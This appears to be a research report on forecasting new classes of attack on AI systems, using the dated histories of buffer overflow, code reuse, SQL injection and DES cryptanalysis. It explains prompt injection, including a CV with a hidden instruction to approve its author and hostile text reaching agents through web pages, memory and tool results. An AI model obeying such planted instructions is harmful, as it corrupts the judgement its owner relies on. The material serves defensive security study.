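# Forecasting new classes of attack on AI systems from the history of computer security

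## What counts as an attack class, and which dates to record

An attack class is a set of attacks that exploit the same broken assumption, whatever product they hit. Security researchers have described many classes over several decades, and some were possible for years before anyone demonstrated them publicly. AI models and the programs companies build around them have a much shorter record. A forecaster predicting new classes of attack on them has to learn from both records, and neither is much use without a consistent definition of a class and a fixed set of dates to record for each one.

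### One flaw and its class

*CWE-89*, an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of weaknesses, gives the example of a website that stores lists of items for its users in a database. When a user types an item's name, the site builds a query in SQL, the language most such databases accept, to fetch the items that have that name and belong to that user. The programmer has written the site so that it pastes the user's text into the query between two quotation marks. If the text itself contains a quotation mark, the database treats that mark as the end of the name and reads whatever follows as more of the query. A user can then add a condition that is always true and get back every item in the table, including those that belong to other users.

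The programmer wrongly assumed that a user's text would be treated only as text. The resulting flaw is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which cover how publicly known flaws are numbered, define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that someone can use to do harm. An exploit is the input or program that uses the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about.

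An attack class, such as SQL injection, covers every site whose programmer made the same mistake, while a flaw in one product is an instance of the class. According to MITRE, attackers compromised a large number of web servers in 2008 with a single string of text that worked against many different programs. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, lists 28,532 vulnerability records for SQL injection on its page *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command*, though some may be duplicates.

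A programmer can repair one instance of SQL injection by hand, for example by stripping out quotation marks, but this alters names like O'Reilly, and lists of forbidden characters tend to miss something. With a parameterised query, the site sends the database a query with a blank in it and sends the user's text separately, so the database never reads that text as part of the query. This is a class-level defence, meaning one that removes the enabling condition or limits the harm of every instance, including those nobody has found. The enabling condition is the design feature that, once in wide use, makes a class possible. In SQL injection, that feature is sending the query and the user's text to the database as one string.

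### How models and agents take in text

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Training on large amounts of text sets the numbers it uses to predict, so anyone who can slip text into the training data can influence the model before anyone uses it. When someone uses the model, the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents the software has fetched all go into one sequence. David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model does not inherently distinguish between instructions and data in that sequence.

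An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a file system or a mail account. The model writes a request, and a program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input sequence, from which the model continues. A web page that the agent opens therefore sits in the same sequence as its owner's instructions. The program may also save notes from one session as memory and load them into a later one, so a stranger's text can return weeks afterwards. Messages from other agents arrive as text too. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assume one further route, in which the operator keeps training the model on data from its daily use, so what outsiders write to the system may later change the model itself.

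Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions in text that it should only read. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden an instruction in their CV to approve them for interview.

### Five dates and four intervals

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) traces a single flaw from birth through discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity and scripting (when someone automates the attack) to death. A class of attack has no single birth or patch, so it needs other dates, but two of the paper's observations still apply. Nobody can reliably date the original discovery of a flaw, because the discoverer may never tell anyone. Correction, publicity and scripting can also happen in any order after the first disclosure. It is therefore better to record the first public demonstration of a class than its first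 discovery, and the record has to allow for attackers who found it before researchers did.

| Date | What to record |
|---|---|
| E | The enabling condition is in wide use |
| W | Someone publishes the first written warning that the attack is possible |
| D | Someone gives the first public demonstration of a working attack |
| U | Attackers make the first known use of it against a real victim |
| F | A class-level defence becomes generally available |

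Four intervals follow by subtraction:

- Latency = D − E, the time for which the attack was possible and nobody had shown it.
- Warning lead = D − W, the time for which a written warning was there to read.
- Exploitation lag = U − D, which is negative when attackers came first.
- Defence lag = F − D, the wait for a defence against the whole class.

Suppose that a risky feature became common in 1990, an engineer described the danger in print in 1994 and a researcher demonstrated the attack in 1998. Investigators later traced a break-in of 1997 to the same trick, and a class-level defence reached the market in 2003. The latency is eight years, the warning lead four, the exploitation lag minus one and the defence lag five. (The case is invented.)

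The hard part of measuring the time between two events is choosing which dates to use. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, found that flaws in eleven open-source projects survived about four years on average, with roughly two for the browser Chromium and seven for the encryption library OpenSSL. An earlier study, which estimated only a lower bound, got a result that differed by an order of magnitude. Even a single numbered flaw can have several possible start dates. One Linux record covers missing checks in several manufacturers' Bluetooth drivers, and the five code changes responsible span eight years. Alexopoulos and colleagues measured from the oldest change.

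Of the five dates for a class, E is the least precise, because "wide use" has no natural threshold. It is best read as the year in which mainstream products had the feature, or as a range of years if the evidence is unclear. Arbaugh and colleagues made a similar choice for single flaws. They treat a flaw as existing only once someone may deploy the product, so its time in a developer's test build does not count.

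Some dates will be missing. Where no one has found a written warning, the warning lead is left blank rather than recorded as zero. Where a class still has no defence, the record can give only a minimum for its defence lag. The problem is worse for latency, because researchers can measure only delays that have already ended, a bias called right truncation. For a feature that came into wide use in 2023, today's data can include a latency of one year but not one of twelve, so young technologies look quicker to break than they are.

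When several parties find the same flaw or attack class without learning of it from one another (independent rediscovery), D is the date of the earliest public demonstration.

### When an attack is a new class

An attack belongs to a new class if it would still have worked had every product had a complete fix for every class known at the time. A complete fix removes the enabling condition everywhere, even if no engineer yet knows how to do that.

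Many attacks that made the news fail this test. Arbaugh and colleagues studied a flaw in phf, a small directory program that came with two popular web servers. The program built a command line from whatever the visitor typed, and its filter missed the newline character. Intrusions continued for more than two and a half years after Jennifer Myers published the flaw in February 1996. But the flaw was an instance of command injection, the class in which a program pastes a user's text into a command, and a program that never did so would have been safe.

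Evasion, by contrast, is clearly specific to machine learning. An attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. For example, a vision system might classify an altered stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attack can work even if every password check in the system is sound and every database query is parameterised, because the error is in what the model learned from its data, and fixes for ordinary software don't correct that. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), likewise treats the statistical nature of machine learning as a source of attacks "beyond the threats faced by traditional software systems".

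Specialists disagree about whether prompt injection is a new class of attack. MITRE's *CWE-1427* files it under command injection and rates cleaning the user's input as a highly effective remedy, which would make it an old class in a new product. In the entry's supporting example, a chatbot explains the difference between two catalogue entries, and an attacker types an extra order after an entry number. The programmer can stop this by accepting only a well-formed number. David C disagrees with this classification because parameterised queries rely on a database handling commands and values differently, and a model makes no such distinction for a fix to enforce. A filter for suspicious phrases would also fail, because there are endless ways to reword an order. In an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat, the attacker would use another wording.

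The test supports David C's view here. If no program anywhere pasted a user's text into a command for a database or an operating system, the hidden line in the CV would still work on the recruiter's model. MITRE's remedy needs input with a narrow format, which a CV or an email does not have. MITRE also notes that injection through third-party sources may have a different root cause.

An enabling condition has to name a design feature that someone could, at least in principle, remove. Broadening the old condition to "data can act as instructions" would preserve the old label, but the condition would no longer meet this requirement. David C traces SQL injection, cross-site scripting (in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser) and buffer overflows (in which input spills past the memory set aside for it) to that common problem, yet no single fix removes it. Parameterised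 queries, for example, prevent SQL injection but not buffer overflows.

A harder objection starts from David C's own preferred description of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting for them. That class is old, and one remedy is to give the deputy only the rights of whoever originated the request. David C passes on a version for models, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that reads a party's text should drop to that party's privileges. This would stop a stranger's email from making an agent forward private files.

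Restricting the model to the candidate's rights would not work in the CV example, because the candidate has no right to score the CV. The model could not score it either, and the recruiter would have no product. The attack corrupts the judgement that the owner wanted from the model. This report therefore counts prompt injection as a new class, though someone concerned only with agents and their tools could reasonably classify it as a confused deputy attack.

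### How to count

The number of attack classes depends on which list is used. The NIST index by Vassilev and colleagues has 23 distinct attacks on AI systems. Kiribuchi and colleagues cover much the same ground with eleven, or sixteen if their entry on extracting information about training data is split into the six attacks it contains. Their prompt injection entry corresponds to six entries in the NIST index. Much of the gap arises because NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's aim, so model poisoning (tampering with the model itself) has three separate entries. A forecaster who used the two lists to estimate how many new classes appear per year would get about twice the rate from the longer one, even though the underlying attacks are nearly the same.

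Catalogues of ordinary software weaknesses have the same problem on a larger scale. The forerunner of MITRE's catalogue sorted more than 1,500 real flaws into 290 types. By October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), the catalogue held 956 weaknesses, but it had also expanded into hardware, and its entries vary in generality. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* lists four levels, from "pillar" at the top through "class" and "base" to "variant". SQL injection is a "base" weakness, so MITRE's "class" is broader than an attack class.

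The CVE Program offers a better precedent, although its rules cover single flaws. They count two reported flaws separately if each can be fixed independently, and they treat conditions that cause harm only in combination as one vulnerability. This report adapts that test to attack classes. Two attacks belong to separate classes if removing the enabling condition of either one would leave the other working. If removing one condition stops both attacks and removing the other stops only one, the narrower attack belongs to the wider class. The product, the attacker's aim and the delivery route don't affect the classification.

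The rule merges NIST's three kinds of model poisoning into one class. It also merges direct prompt injection, in which the hostile text comes from the user, with indirect prompt injection, in which it comes from a document, because a model that kept instructions apart from the text it reads would resist both. Kiribuchi and colleagues also put jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its maker's rules, under prompt injection. The rule makes it a separate class because the user is entitled to give instructions, so keeping instructions apart from other text would not help. Two of their eleven types, code injection and Rowhammer, are old classes. Rowhammer is a hardware fault in which rapid access to one row of memory flips bits in the next.

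Each class counts once, however many instances it has. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists 29 records under the prompt injection label, about a thousandth of the figure for SQL injection, but each counts as one class. The prompt injection label entered MITRE's catalogue only in November 2024, so the small number is weak evidence that the attack is rare. When a class is in dispute, as prompt injection is, the main count keeps it separate, and any result that would change if it were merged with another class should be reported with both totals.

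## How long past attack classes stayed latent

Buffer overflow has the longest written history of the classes in this section, and that history shows almost every difficulty in dating a class. Code reuse and SQL injection show how much the measured latency depends on the chosen start date. After the three histories, a table lists the dates for these classes and five more.

### Buffer overflow

A program sets aside a fixed stretch of memory, called a buffer, and copies input into it. If the programmer did not check the input's length, a long input runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever comes next. The buffer is often on the stack, the memory where a running program keeps the working data of its current functions. The stack also holds each function's return address, the location of the instruction the processor will run when that function finishes. An attacker who overwrites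 a return address controls what the processor does next. In the classic attack, it runs instructions the attacker sent as part of the input.

A study for the US Air Force described the danger in print in October 1972. Shostack + Friends' *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008) quotes the main passage, which describes an operating system that moved data between its own memory and the user's without checking the addresses properly, so a user could put code into the system and "seize control of the machine". This flaw involves unchecked addresses rather than an input that is too long, so it could be considered related to an overflow but distinct from it. But the panel behind the study also warned that a FORTRAN programmer who could write outside the area set aside for their data could escape the language's restrictions, which is much closer to an overflow. So 1972 is a fair date for the first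 written warning (W). The panel was describing systems already in service, so the enabling condition (E) dates from 1972 or earlier.

The first known attack came sixteen years later. In *Nervous System*, a short history of the attack, Kalat suggests reasons for the gap. Most computers of 1972 had little protection beyond weak passwords, so attackers had easier ways in. An overflow also required detailed knowledge of the target's inner workings, and it was useful only where enough similar machines shared a network. Manufacturers also learned little from each other's mistakes. The US National Bureau of Standards (1976) gave them drafts of a report on operating system security and lists of specific flaws, hoping to stop the same flaws from reappearing in one system after another.

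On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Spafford explains in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that the worm got into some machines through fingerd, a small Unix service that gave out information about a machine's users. The service read each request with gets, a standard C routine that never checks whether the input fits in the memory set aside for it. The worm sent a request that was too long and overwrote part of the stack, an attack known as a buffer overflow. It affected an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 machines then on the Internet. Programmers at Berkeley had posted patches by the following evening, but the patches fixed only the particular flaws the worm had used. The gets routine stayed in the C standard, and Spafford wrote fifteen years later that people had since discovered hundreds of buffer overflow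 vulnerabilities.

Morris didn't publish his method, but staff at many sites captured copies of the worm and analyzed them within hours. On the definitions used here, 1988 is therefore the year of both the first public demonstration (D) and the first use against real victims (U).

The first deliberate demonstration with the method explained came on 13 February 1995, when Thomas Lopatic told a security mailing list that he had broken into his own web server. *NCSA httpd 1.3 exploit script has been posted* (Huddleston, 1995) preserves his message. The server accepted requests of up to 8,192 characters and copied part of each into a 256-character buffer. Lopatic remarked that the bug resembled the one in fingerd. NCSA (1995), the American supercomputing centre that wrote the server, issued a patch with a notice that dated the discovery to 17 February, four days after Lopatic's message. The error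 is small, but it is a reason to date an attack class from the original message rather than the vendor's account.

Two tutorials followed Lopatic's message, according to *Memory Errors* by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues, the fullest history of this period. The first was a private note that Peiter Zatko wrote shortly after the message. The second was the famous "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", which Elias Levy published under the name Aleph One. Kalat dates it to November 1996 and calls it a cookbook. Van der Veen and colleagues find almost no discussion of countermeasures before these two texts and a great deal after them. A patch that stopped Linux from running instructions on the stack appeared in April 1997, and StackGuard, which detects overwritten return addresses, was announced that December.

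Shostack sees this as a case against secrecy, because open discussion led engineers to build defences into compilers and operating systems. The timing fits, but the 1988 worm was also widely publicised and had no such effect, so publicity can't be the whole explanation. The difference may have been a recipe that any engineer could reproduce, or it may have been that the web had given attackers more targets by 1996, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

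### Code reuse

Alexander Peslyak, known as Solar Designer, wrote the Linux patch. He answered questions about it on 13 April 1997 in *2nd Linux kernel patch to remove stack exec*, and a month later *Non-executable stack* announced a new version. With the patch installed, an attacker could still overwrite a return address, but the processor would not run instructions placed on the stack.

An attacker can get around a non-executable stack without injecting any instructions, by pointing the return address at code that the program has already loaded, such as a function in the standard C library (libc) that starts other programs. Solar Designer described this method, return-into-libc, on 6 June in *Non-executable stack patch*, but said he had not tried it. On 10 August, in *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)*, he posted working exploits and a revised patch that made them harder to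 carry out. The warning lead was about two months, though it may have been slightly longer, since he mentions that people had discussed the method on the Linux kernel mailing list "a few months ago".

Attackers and defenders then responded to each other for a decade. Rafal Wojtczuk found a way past the revised patch. Processor makers built the ban on running data into their hardware. Return-into-libc also stopped working on the new 64-bit machines, because functions there take their first arguments from the processor's registers instead of the stack. Krahmer (2005), in *x86-64 buffer overflow exploits and the borrowed code chunks exploitation technique*, got round this with short snippets of existing code, some of which load the registers. Each snippet ends in a return instruction, which passes control to the next. In 2007 *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* developed the idea into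 return-oriented programming, in which an attacker chains enough snippets to perform any computation.

Code reuse passes the test for a new class, although this isn't obvious. If every program checked the length of everything it wrote to memory, an overflow could no longer reach the return address. But Krahmer points out that an attacker can also get there through a format string flaw, in which a program uses the attacker's text as the template for its output. Nobody had publicly described format string attacks in 1997, so a complete fix for every class known then would still have left code reuse possible. Conversely, if the processor accepted only legitimate return addresses, an overflow could still alter other data.

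The enabling condition for code reuse is harder to date. Programs had been following return addresses from memory that an attacker could overwrite since at least the fingerd attack of 1988, so anyone could have attempted code reuse then, and its latency is at least nine years. Hardly anyone had a reason to try it until April 1997, when a patch blocked the simpler attack. Measuring from the patch would give a latency of four months, but the patch did not make code reuse possible. Solar Designer notes that his method sometimes works better than the usual one even where the stack is executable.

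### SQL injection

On 25 December 1998, the hacker magazine *Phrack* published *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* by rain.forest.puppy (1998), the pseudonym of Jeff Forristal. The article describes weaknesses in Microsoft's web software, including sample pages that expose files and a mail form that anyone can use. Near the end, it describes the attack now called SQL injection. Forristal had no name for this class of attack and wrote of people who "piggyback" commands onto a site's own.

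Forristal had noticed that Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 accepted several commands in a row, so a visitor could add a command to the text that a web page pasted into its query. One of Microsoft's two page formats tried to prevent this by doubling any quotation marks in the text, but this did not protect numeric values, which have no quotation marks around them in a query. The other format had no protection. A colleague reported the problem to Microsoft, and by Forristal's account the company replied that it was not a problem. Forristal had tested only this database, so the first public account of SQL injection described what looked like a quirk of one product, though he asked readers whether Oracle and Informix had the same trouble.

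The article's best advice is to stop building raw SQL in web pages and to pass the visitor's input to the database as parameters. This defends against the whole class and was available by the day of the demonstration, so the defence lag is zero or negative. That is odd for a class with tens of thousands of recorded instances, but the date F marks when a defence became available to programmers, and many didn't use it.

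An attack on a real site came within two years of the article, but criminals took much longer to use the technique broadly. In May 1999 Forristal and Matthew Astley published an advisory on a related flaw that let a database query take full control of a web server (quoted in a reply by Aithal, *NT ODBC Remote Compromise*, 1999). By 3 February 2000 Forristal had used SQL to break into the website PacketStorm, as he recounted in *How I hacked Packetstorm*. In eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009), Tom Cross of IBM said criminals had begun using the technique broadly only a year or eighteen months earlier. That fits the mass compromise of 2008 in MITRE's catalogue and the timing of Microsoft's response. In June 2008, nine and a half years after the article, *SQL Injection Attacks Exploiting Unverified User Data Input* (Cushman) announced three tools to help Microsoft's customers deal with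 the attacks.

The best evidence for the enabling condition is Forristal's recollection. In *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?*, he told Kerner that few websites in the late 1990s used a full SQL Server database and many used the simpler Microsoft Access. The feature was still spreading when he found the weakness in it. If E is 1998, the latency is close to zero.

### The dates together

In the table, "by 1988" means the feature was in ordinary use by that year and perhaps long before. For the classes that depend on C programs, 1988 is the year the worm showed how many machines ran them. A dash means no reliable date was available. The dates for the two hardware classes come from *Have vulnerabilities been used in real world attacks?*, a public list of famous flaws whose entries end in 2018. These classes are Rowhammer, the memory fault described earlier, and speculative execution, in which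 attackers exploit work that a processor does in advance and then discards.

| Class | E | W | D | U | F | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | by 1972 | 1972 | 1988 | 1988 | none for existing C programs by about 2011 | Kalat; Spafford; van der Veen and colleagues |
| Heap overflow | by 1988 | – | 1998 | – | as above | van der Veen and colleagues |
| Code reuse | by 1988 | June 1997 | August 1997 | – | none in mainstream systems by about 2011 | Solar Designer (June); Solar Designer (August); van der Veen and colleagues |
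| SQL injection | by 1998 | – | December 1998 | February 2000 | by 1998 | rain.forest.puppy; rain forest puppy |
| Format strings | by 1988 | – | September 1999 | – | 2010 (Windows) | van der Veen and colleagues |
| Null pointer | by 1988 | – | 2008 | – | – | van der Veen and colleagues |
| Rowhammer | – | – | 2015 | none documented by 2018 | – | *Have vulnerabilities been used in real world attacks?* |
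| Speculative execution | about 1995 | – | 2018 | none documented by 2018 | – | *Have vulnerabilities been used in real world attacks?* (D and U) |

Heap overflow is the same mistake as buffer overflow in a different region of memory. Checking the length of every write would end both, so they are a single class under the counting rule, and the sums below exclude the heap row. A null pointer is an address that stands for "nothing here", and a program that follows one usually crashes. The date in the null pointer row is the year Mark Dowd showed that an attacker could use such a mistake to run code.

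Five other well-known classes belong in a longer table:

- cross-site scripting
- cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send orders to a site where the visitor is logged in
- timing side channels, which reveal a secret through how long a computation takes
- padding oracles, which decrypt a message by watching how a server reacts to altered copies of it
- dependency confusion, in which a build tool fetches a stranger's package because it has the same name as a private one

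Their dates still need checking against the original papers and postings. The public list includes POODLE, a padding oracle attack from 2014, but it was a late instance of the class, so its date doesn't show when the class began.

Five classes have both of the dates needed for a latency:

- Buffer overflow: 1988 − 1972 = 16 years
- Code reuse: 1997 − 1988 = 9 years
- SQL injection: 1998 − 1998 = 0 years
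- Format strings: 1999 − 1988 = 11 years
- Null pointer: 2008 − 1988 = 20 years

From shortest to longest, the latencies are 0, 9, 11, 16 and 20 years, with a median of 11. Each feature may be older than the year given, so these latencies and their median are minimums. Adding speculative execution, at 23 years (1995 to 2018), would raise the median to 13.5, but 1995 is only a rough date for when the technique reached mainstream processors. Counting heap overflow separately would add a latency of 10 years to the original five and lower the median to 10.5.

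There is less evidence on the exploitation lag, which is based on three classes. The lag is zero for buffer overflow. For SQL injection it is at most 13 months, from December 1998 to February 2000, if a researcher's own break-in counts as an attack. For Rowhammer it is at least three years, because no attack had been documented when the list ends. The median is therefore at most 13 months, and the upper end of the range is unknown.

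### Moving the first date

Kalat's account of the 1970s suggests that latency could instead be counted from when an attack became worth attempting. Buffer overflow would then start around 1988, when enough similar machines shared a network, and code reuse in April 1997, when the first defence arrived. SQL injection would still start in 1998, and nothing in the record suggests a later start for format strings or null pointers. The latencies become 0, 0, 0, 11 and 20 years, and the median falls from 11 years to zero.

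Other assumptions give longer latencies. SQL had been an American standard since 1986, and programs other than web pages could paste a user's text into a query. If that is the enabling condition, the latency of SQL injection is 12 years. If Lopatic's 1995 demonstration of a buffer overflow is counted as the first, the latency of buffer overflows is 23 years. With both changes, the five latencies are 9, 11, 12, 20 and 23 years, and the median is 12.

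The exploitation lag changes even more with the choice of dates. With Lopatic's date, the lag for buffer overflow is 1988 − 1995 = −7 years, because the worm came first. With Cross's date for broad criminal use, the lag for SQL injection is about ten years. Neither choice is unreasonable. A typical latency for attack classes is therefore of little use without the rule for E, and the same is true of exploitation lags without the rule for U.

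The first starting rule suits a forecaster asking which attacks are already possible. The second, which depends on incentive, is better for asking when somebody will attempt one, but it is easier to abuse. Once an attack is known, an incentive is easy to identify, and a historian who looks for one will usually find it shortly before the discovery.

### Biases in the record

The table can contain only classes that someone has found, a limit known as right truncation, and its figures show the effect. In 2000, the table would have listed latencies of 0, 9, 11 and 16 years, with a median of 10. The null pointer attack had raised the median to 11 by 2010, and speculative execution had raised it to 13.5 by 2020. The median rose because classes with longer latencies were found later, and some of the slowest may still be undiscovered.

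Fame probably pushes the figures up too, but this time misleadingly. If an engineer notices a weakness while a feature is new and rare, the makers can change the design and few people ever hear of it. If nobody notices until the feature is widespread, the weakness affects thousands of products and gets a name. Well-known classes therefore tend to have longer latencies than classes in general. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues documented fifty flaws and warned that these were not a valid statistical sample. That caution applies even more strongly to eight well-known classes.

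Secret use is a bigger problem for measuring these lags, because it leaves no date at all. Of the 34 famous flaws on the public list, only nine have a documented real attack. The list's maintainer says it can cover only attacks that someone has made public, and argues that somebody would probably have documented any attack in wide use. That argument is reasonable for criminals who attack thousands of sites, but weak for an intelligence agency that picks a few targets. The entry for EternalBlue, a flaw in Windows file sharing, cites a newspaper report that the US National Security Agency used it, and the entry for Logjam, an attack on encrypted connections, records only speculation about the same agency. "None documented" for Rowhammer and speculative execution is therefore better evidence that criminals haven't used them than that spies haven't, and the true exploitation lags may be shorter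 than the table implies, or negative.

Early demonstrations can also disappear, as the security company Thinkst discusses in *Memory Corruption and Hacker Folklore*. Much of what hackers worked out in the 1990s circulated as text files and mailing-list posts that nobody archived properly, and academics later published some of it again. Tim Kornau believed he had researched the history of return-oriented programming well, until discussions on Twitter turned up posts missing from his timeline. Such losses make D too late and the latency too long. Secondary histories also contain errors. Van der Veen and colleagues, whose work supplies much of the table, date the same Windows update to August 2004 in one place and August 2005 in another. A one-year error hardly matters for a twenty-year latency, but it would be much larger than the two-month warning lead for code reuse.

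### Why some classes waited longer

The difficulty of running an experiment explains part of the difference. To test a website for SQL injection in 1998, a person needed only a browser and a form. To test an overflow in 1972, they needed time on a large shared computer, which only a limited number of people had. Even in 1995, Lopatic had to know where in memory the server kept its buffer. He attacked a ready-made copy of the program that many sites had downloaded, so the same memory addresses would work on all of them. As computers grew cheaper and more alike, attempts became easier and more people could make them, but the record doesn't show which change mattered more.

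Format string attacks don't fit this explanation well. By the 1990s many people wrote C and had a machine to experiment on, and van der Veen and colleagues describe the flaws as easy to spot and often trivial to fix. Yet the class stayed latent for at least eleven years. The most likely reason is that the cause isn't visible in the code. A line of C that prints a user's text looks harmless because nothing in it shows that certain characters in the text will make the print function read or write other parts of memory. A web programmer, by contrast, could see the code joining the user's text to the query.

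Programs crashed on null pointers all the time. A disclosure in May 2001 drew attention to the problem, but many specialists assumed that a crash was the worst an attacker could achieve. Seven years later, Dowd showed otherwise by attacking Adobe's Flash Player, combining the old mistake with features peculiar to that program. Experiments were easy to run and many people saw the crashes, but this helped little while they believed they already understood them.

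Code reuse faced none of these obstacles. By the mid-1990s the experiment was easy to run and the people who wrote overflow exploits understood the stack well, but they already had an easier attack that worked, just as intruders in the 1970s could guess passwords. Solar Designer's patch blocked that easier attack in April 1997, and a code-reuse attack appeared four months later. Such a long latency is poor evidence that a feature is safe, because it can end as soon as somebody blocks the easier attack.

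## Who found past attack classes, and how often others found them too

The previous section's table and list contain twelve attack classes, counting heap overflow and buffer overflow as one. People working on their own were the first to publicly demonstrate six of them.

| Class | First public finder | Kind of finder |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Robert Morris, a graduate student | Attacker |
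| Code reuse | Solar Designer | Independent |
| SQL injection | Jeff Forristal | Independent |
| Format strings | Tymm Twillman | Independent |
| Null pointer | Mark Dowd of IBM's security arm | Security firm |
| Rowhammer | Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google | Technology company |
| Speculative execution | Four teams | Companies and universities |
| Cross-site scripting | Engineers at Microsoft | Technology company |
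| Cross-site request forgery | Peter Watkins | Independent |
| Timing side channels | Paul Kocher, a consultant | Independent |
| Padding oracles | Serge Vaudenay | Academic |
| Dependency confusion | Alex Birsan, who hunts flaws for rewards | Independent |

The last five rows give the usual credit and are less reliable, because the dates of those classes still need checking. Independent researchers get credit for six classes, technology companies for two, and security firms, academics, attackers and a mixed group for one each. A few rows depend on definitions. If Daniel Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on RSA encryption counts as the first padding oracle, credit for that class moves from a university to a corporate laboratory. If Lopatic's 1995 message counts as the first demonstration of a buffer overflow, attackers no longer get credit for any class in the table.

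The independent researchers mostly found mistakes in common software that one person could test on their own machine, while people backed by an employer found the hardware faults. The period may matter as much as the subject, because five of the six independent finds date from 1996 to 2001, when few companies paid anyone to look for new attacks. Paid staff made most of the later finds.

No government agency appears in the table, but this is only weak evidence that agencies don't find new attack classes, because they rarely publish. The best-documented case of a secret discovery involves a government agency.

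### The attack that IBM kept secret

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that an IBM team designed around 1974 and the US government adopted as a national standard in 1977. It scrambles a 64-bit message in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes part of the secret key into half of the message and passes the result through eight small lookup tables, called S-boxes. The mixing uses XOR (written ⊕), which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ.

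An attacker without the key cannot follow a message through these rounds. Differential cryptanalysis gets round this by following the difference between two messages. If *a* and *b* are matching parts of the two messages and *k* is the part of the key mixed into both, then

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference that enters the S-box and can partly predict the difference that comes out. For one input difference to the first S-box, only eight of the sixteen possible output differences occur, and one of them occurs for 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. The attacker works out a likely chain of differences through all the rounds, has the target encrypt a huge number of chosen pairs, and looks for pairs whose outputs fit the chain. The attacker can then work out bits of the key from those pairs.

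Differential cryptanalysis became public between 1989 and 1990. Adi Shamir showed an attack on a shortened DES at a conference in 1989 without explaining it, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, using it to attack a different cipher. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir (1990) broke an eight-round DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. They could also break versions of up to fifteen rounds faster than by trying every key.

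Four years later Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team had known the technique "as early as 1974". They called it the T attack and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. Under one of their rules, no output difference could occur for more than 8 of the 32 input pairs. Each S-box on the attacker's chain therefore cuts the chain's probability by at least three quarters, and other rules forced any chain through many S-boxes. By Biham and Shamir's later estimate, an attack on the full cipher needs about 160 trillion chosen messages.

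IBM published the cipher but not these rules. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which had advised on the design, the team kept the rules secret because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Outsiders suspected a hidden trap door. Coppersmith had an interest in dispelling that suspicion, but his account can be checked, because the S-boxes had been public since the 1970s and they resist the attack far better than randomly chosen tables would. He says when IBM knew of the technique but not when the NSA learned of it, though the NSA presumably knew by the time of those discussions.

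If wide use began when DES was adopted in 1977, the latency is 1990 − 1977 = 13 years by the public date and 1974 − 1977 = −3 years by the private one, so the designers understood the attack before the cipher was in wide use. Every latency in the previous section likewise measures the time until somebody published an attack, which is an upper limit on the time until somebody knew of it. That is good enough for forecasting the next publication, but a forecaster who uses it to judge whether anyone already has an attack will be too late, in this case by sixteen years.

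One case cannot show how common such secrets are, and this one became public only because an insider chose to talk. Schneier recounts in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* that Shamir then challenged Coppersmith to say he had found no stronger attack on DES since, and that Coppersmith did not answer.

### How long private exploits last

The best evidence on secret knowledge is about individual flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American policy institute RAND, uses records of 207 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The records came from a private group, which the study gives the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. The data exclude another 20 to 30 exploits because they were too sensitive.

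For each exploit, the analysts recorded when the group found the flaw and when an outsider first made it public. They spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching the web, mailing lists and vulnerability databases. They counted any public mention, even if its writer thought the flaw was an ordinary bug.

Only 127 exploits had usable dates and a clear status, and many of those were still secret when the study ended. Because the group had also told Ablon and Bogart about flaws that no outsider had found, they could count those flaws, which a historian of attack classes cannot do. This let them use survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for trials that end while some patients are still alive.

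An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after the group found the flaw, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter became public within 1.5 years, half within about five years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. The average is less certain than the other figures because it assumes that discovery stayed equally likely after the data ended. Neither the type of flaw nor the platform clearly predicted which exploits would last long, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

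The study's most quoted result is that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stockpile of exploits in a year. Ablon and Bogart divided the fourteen years into one-year windows, discarded the exploits that had become public by the end of each window, and took the median share discarded. The figure is 0.87% with 90-day windows and 40% with a single fourteen-year window.

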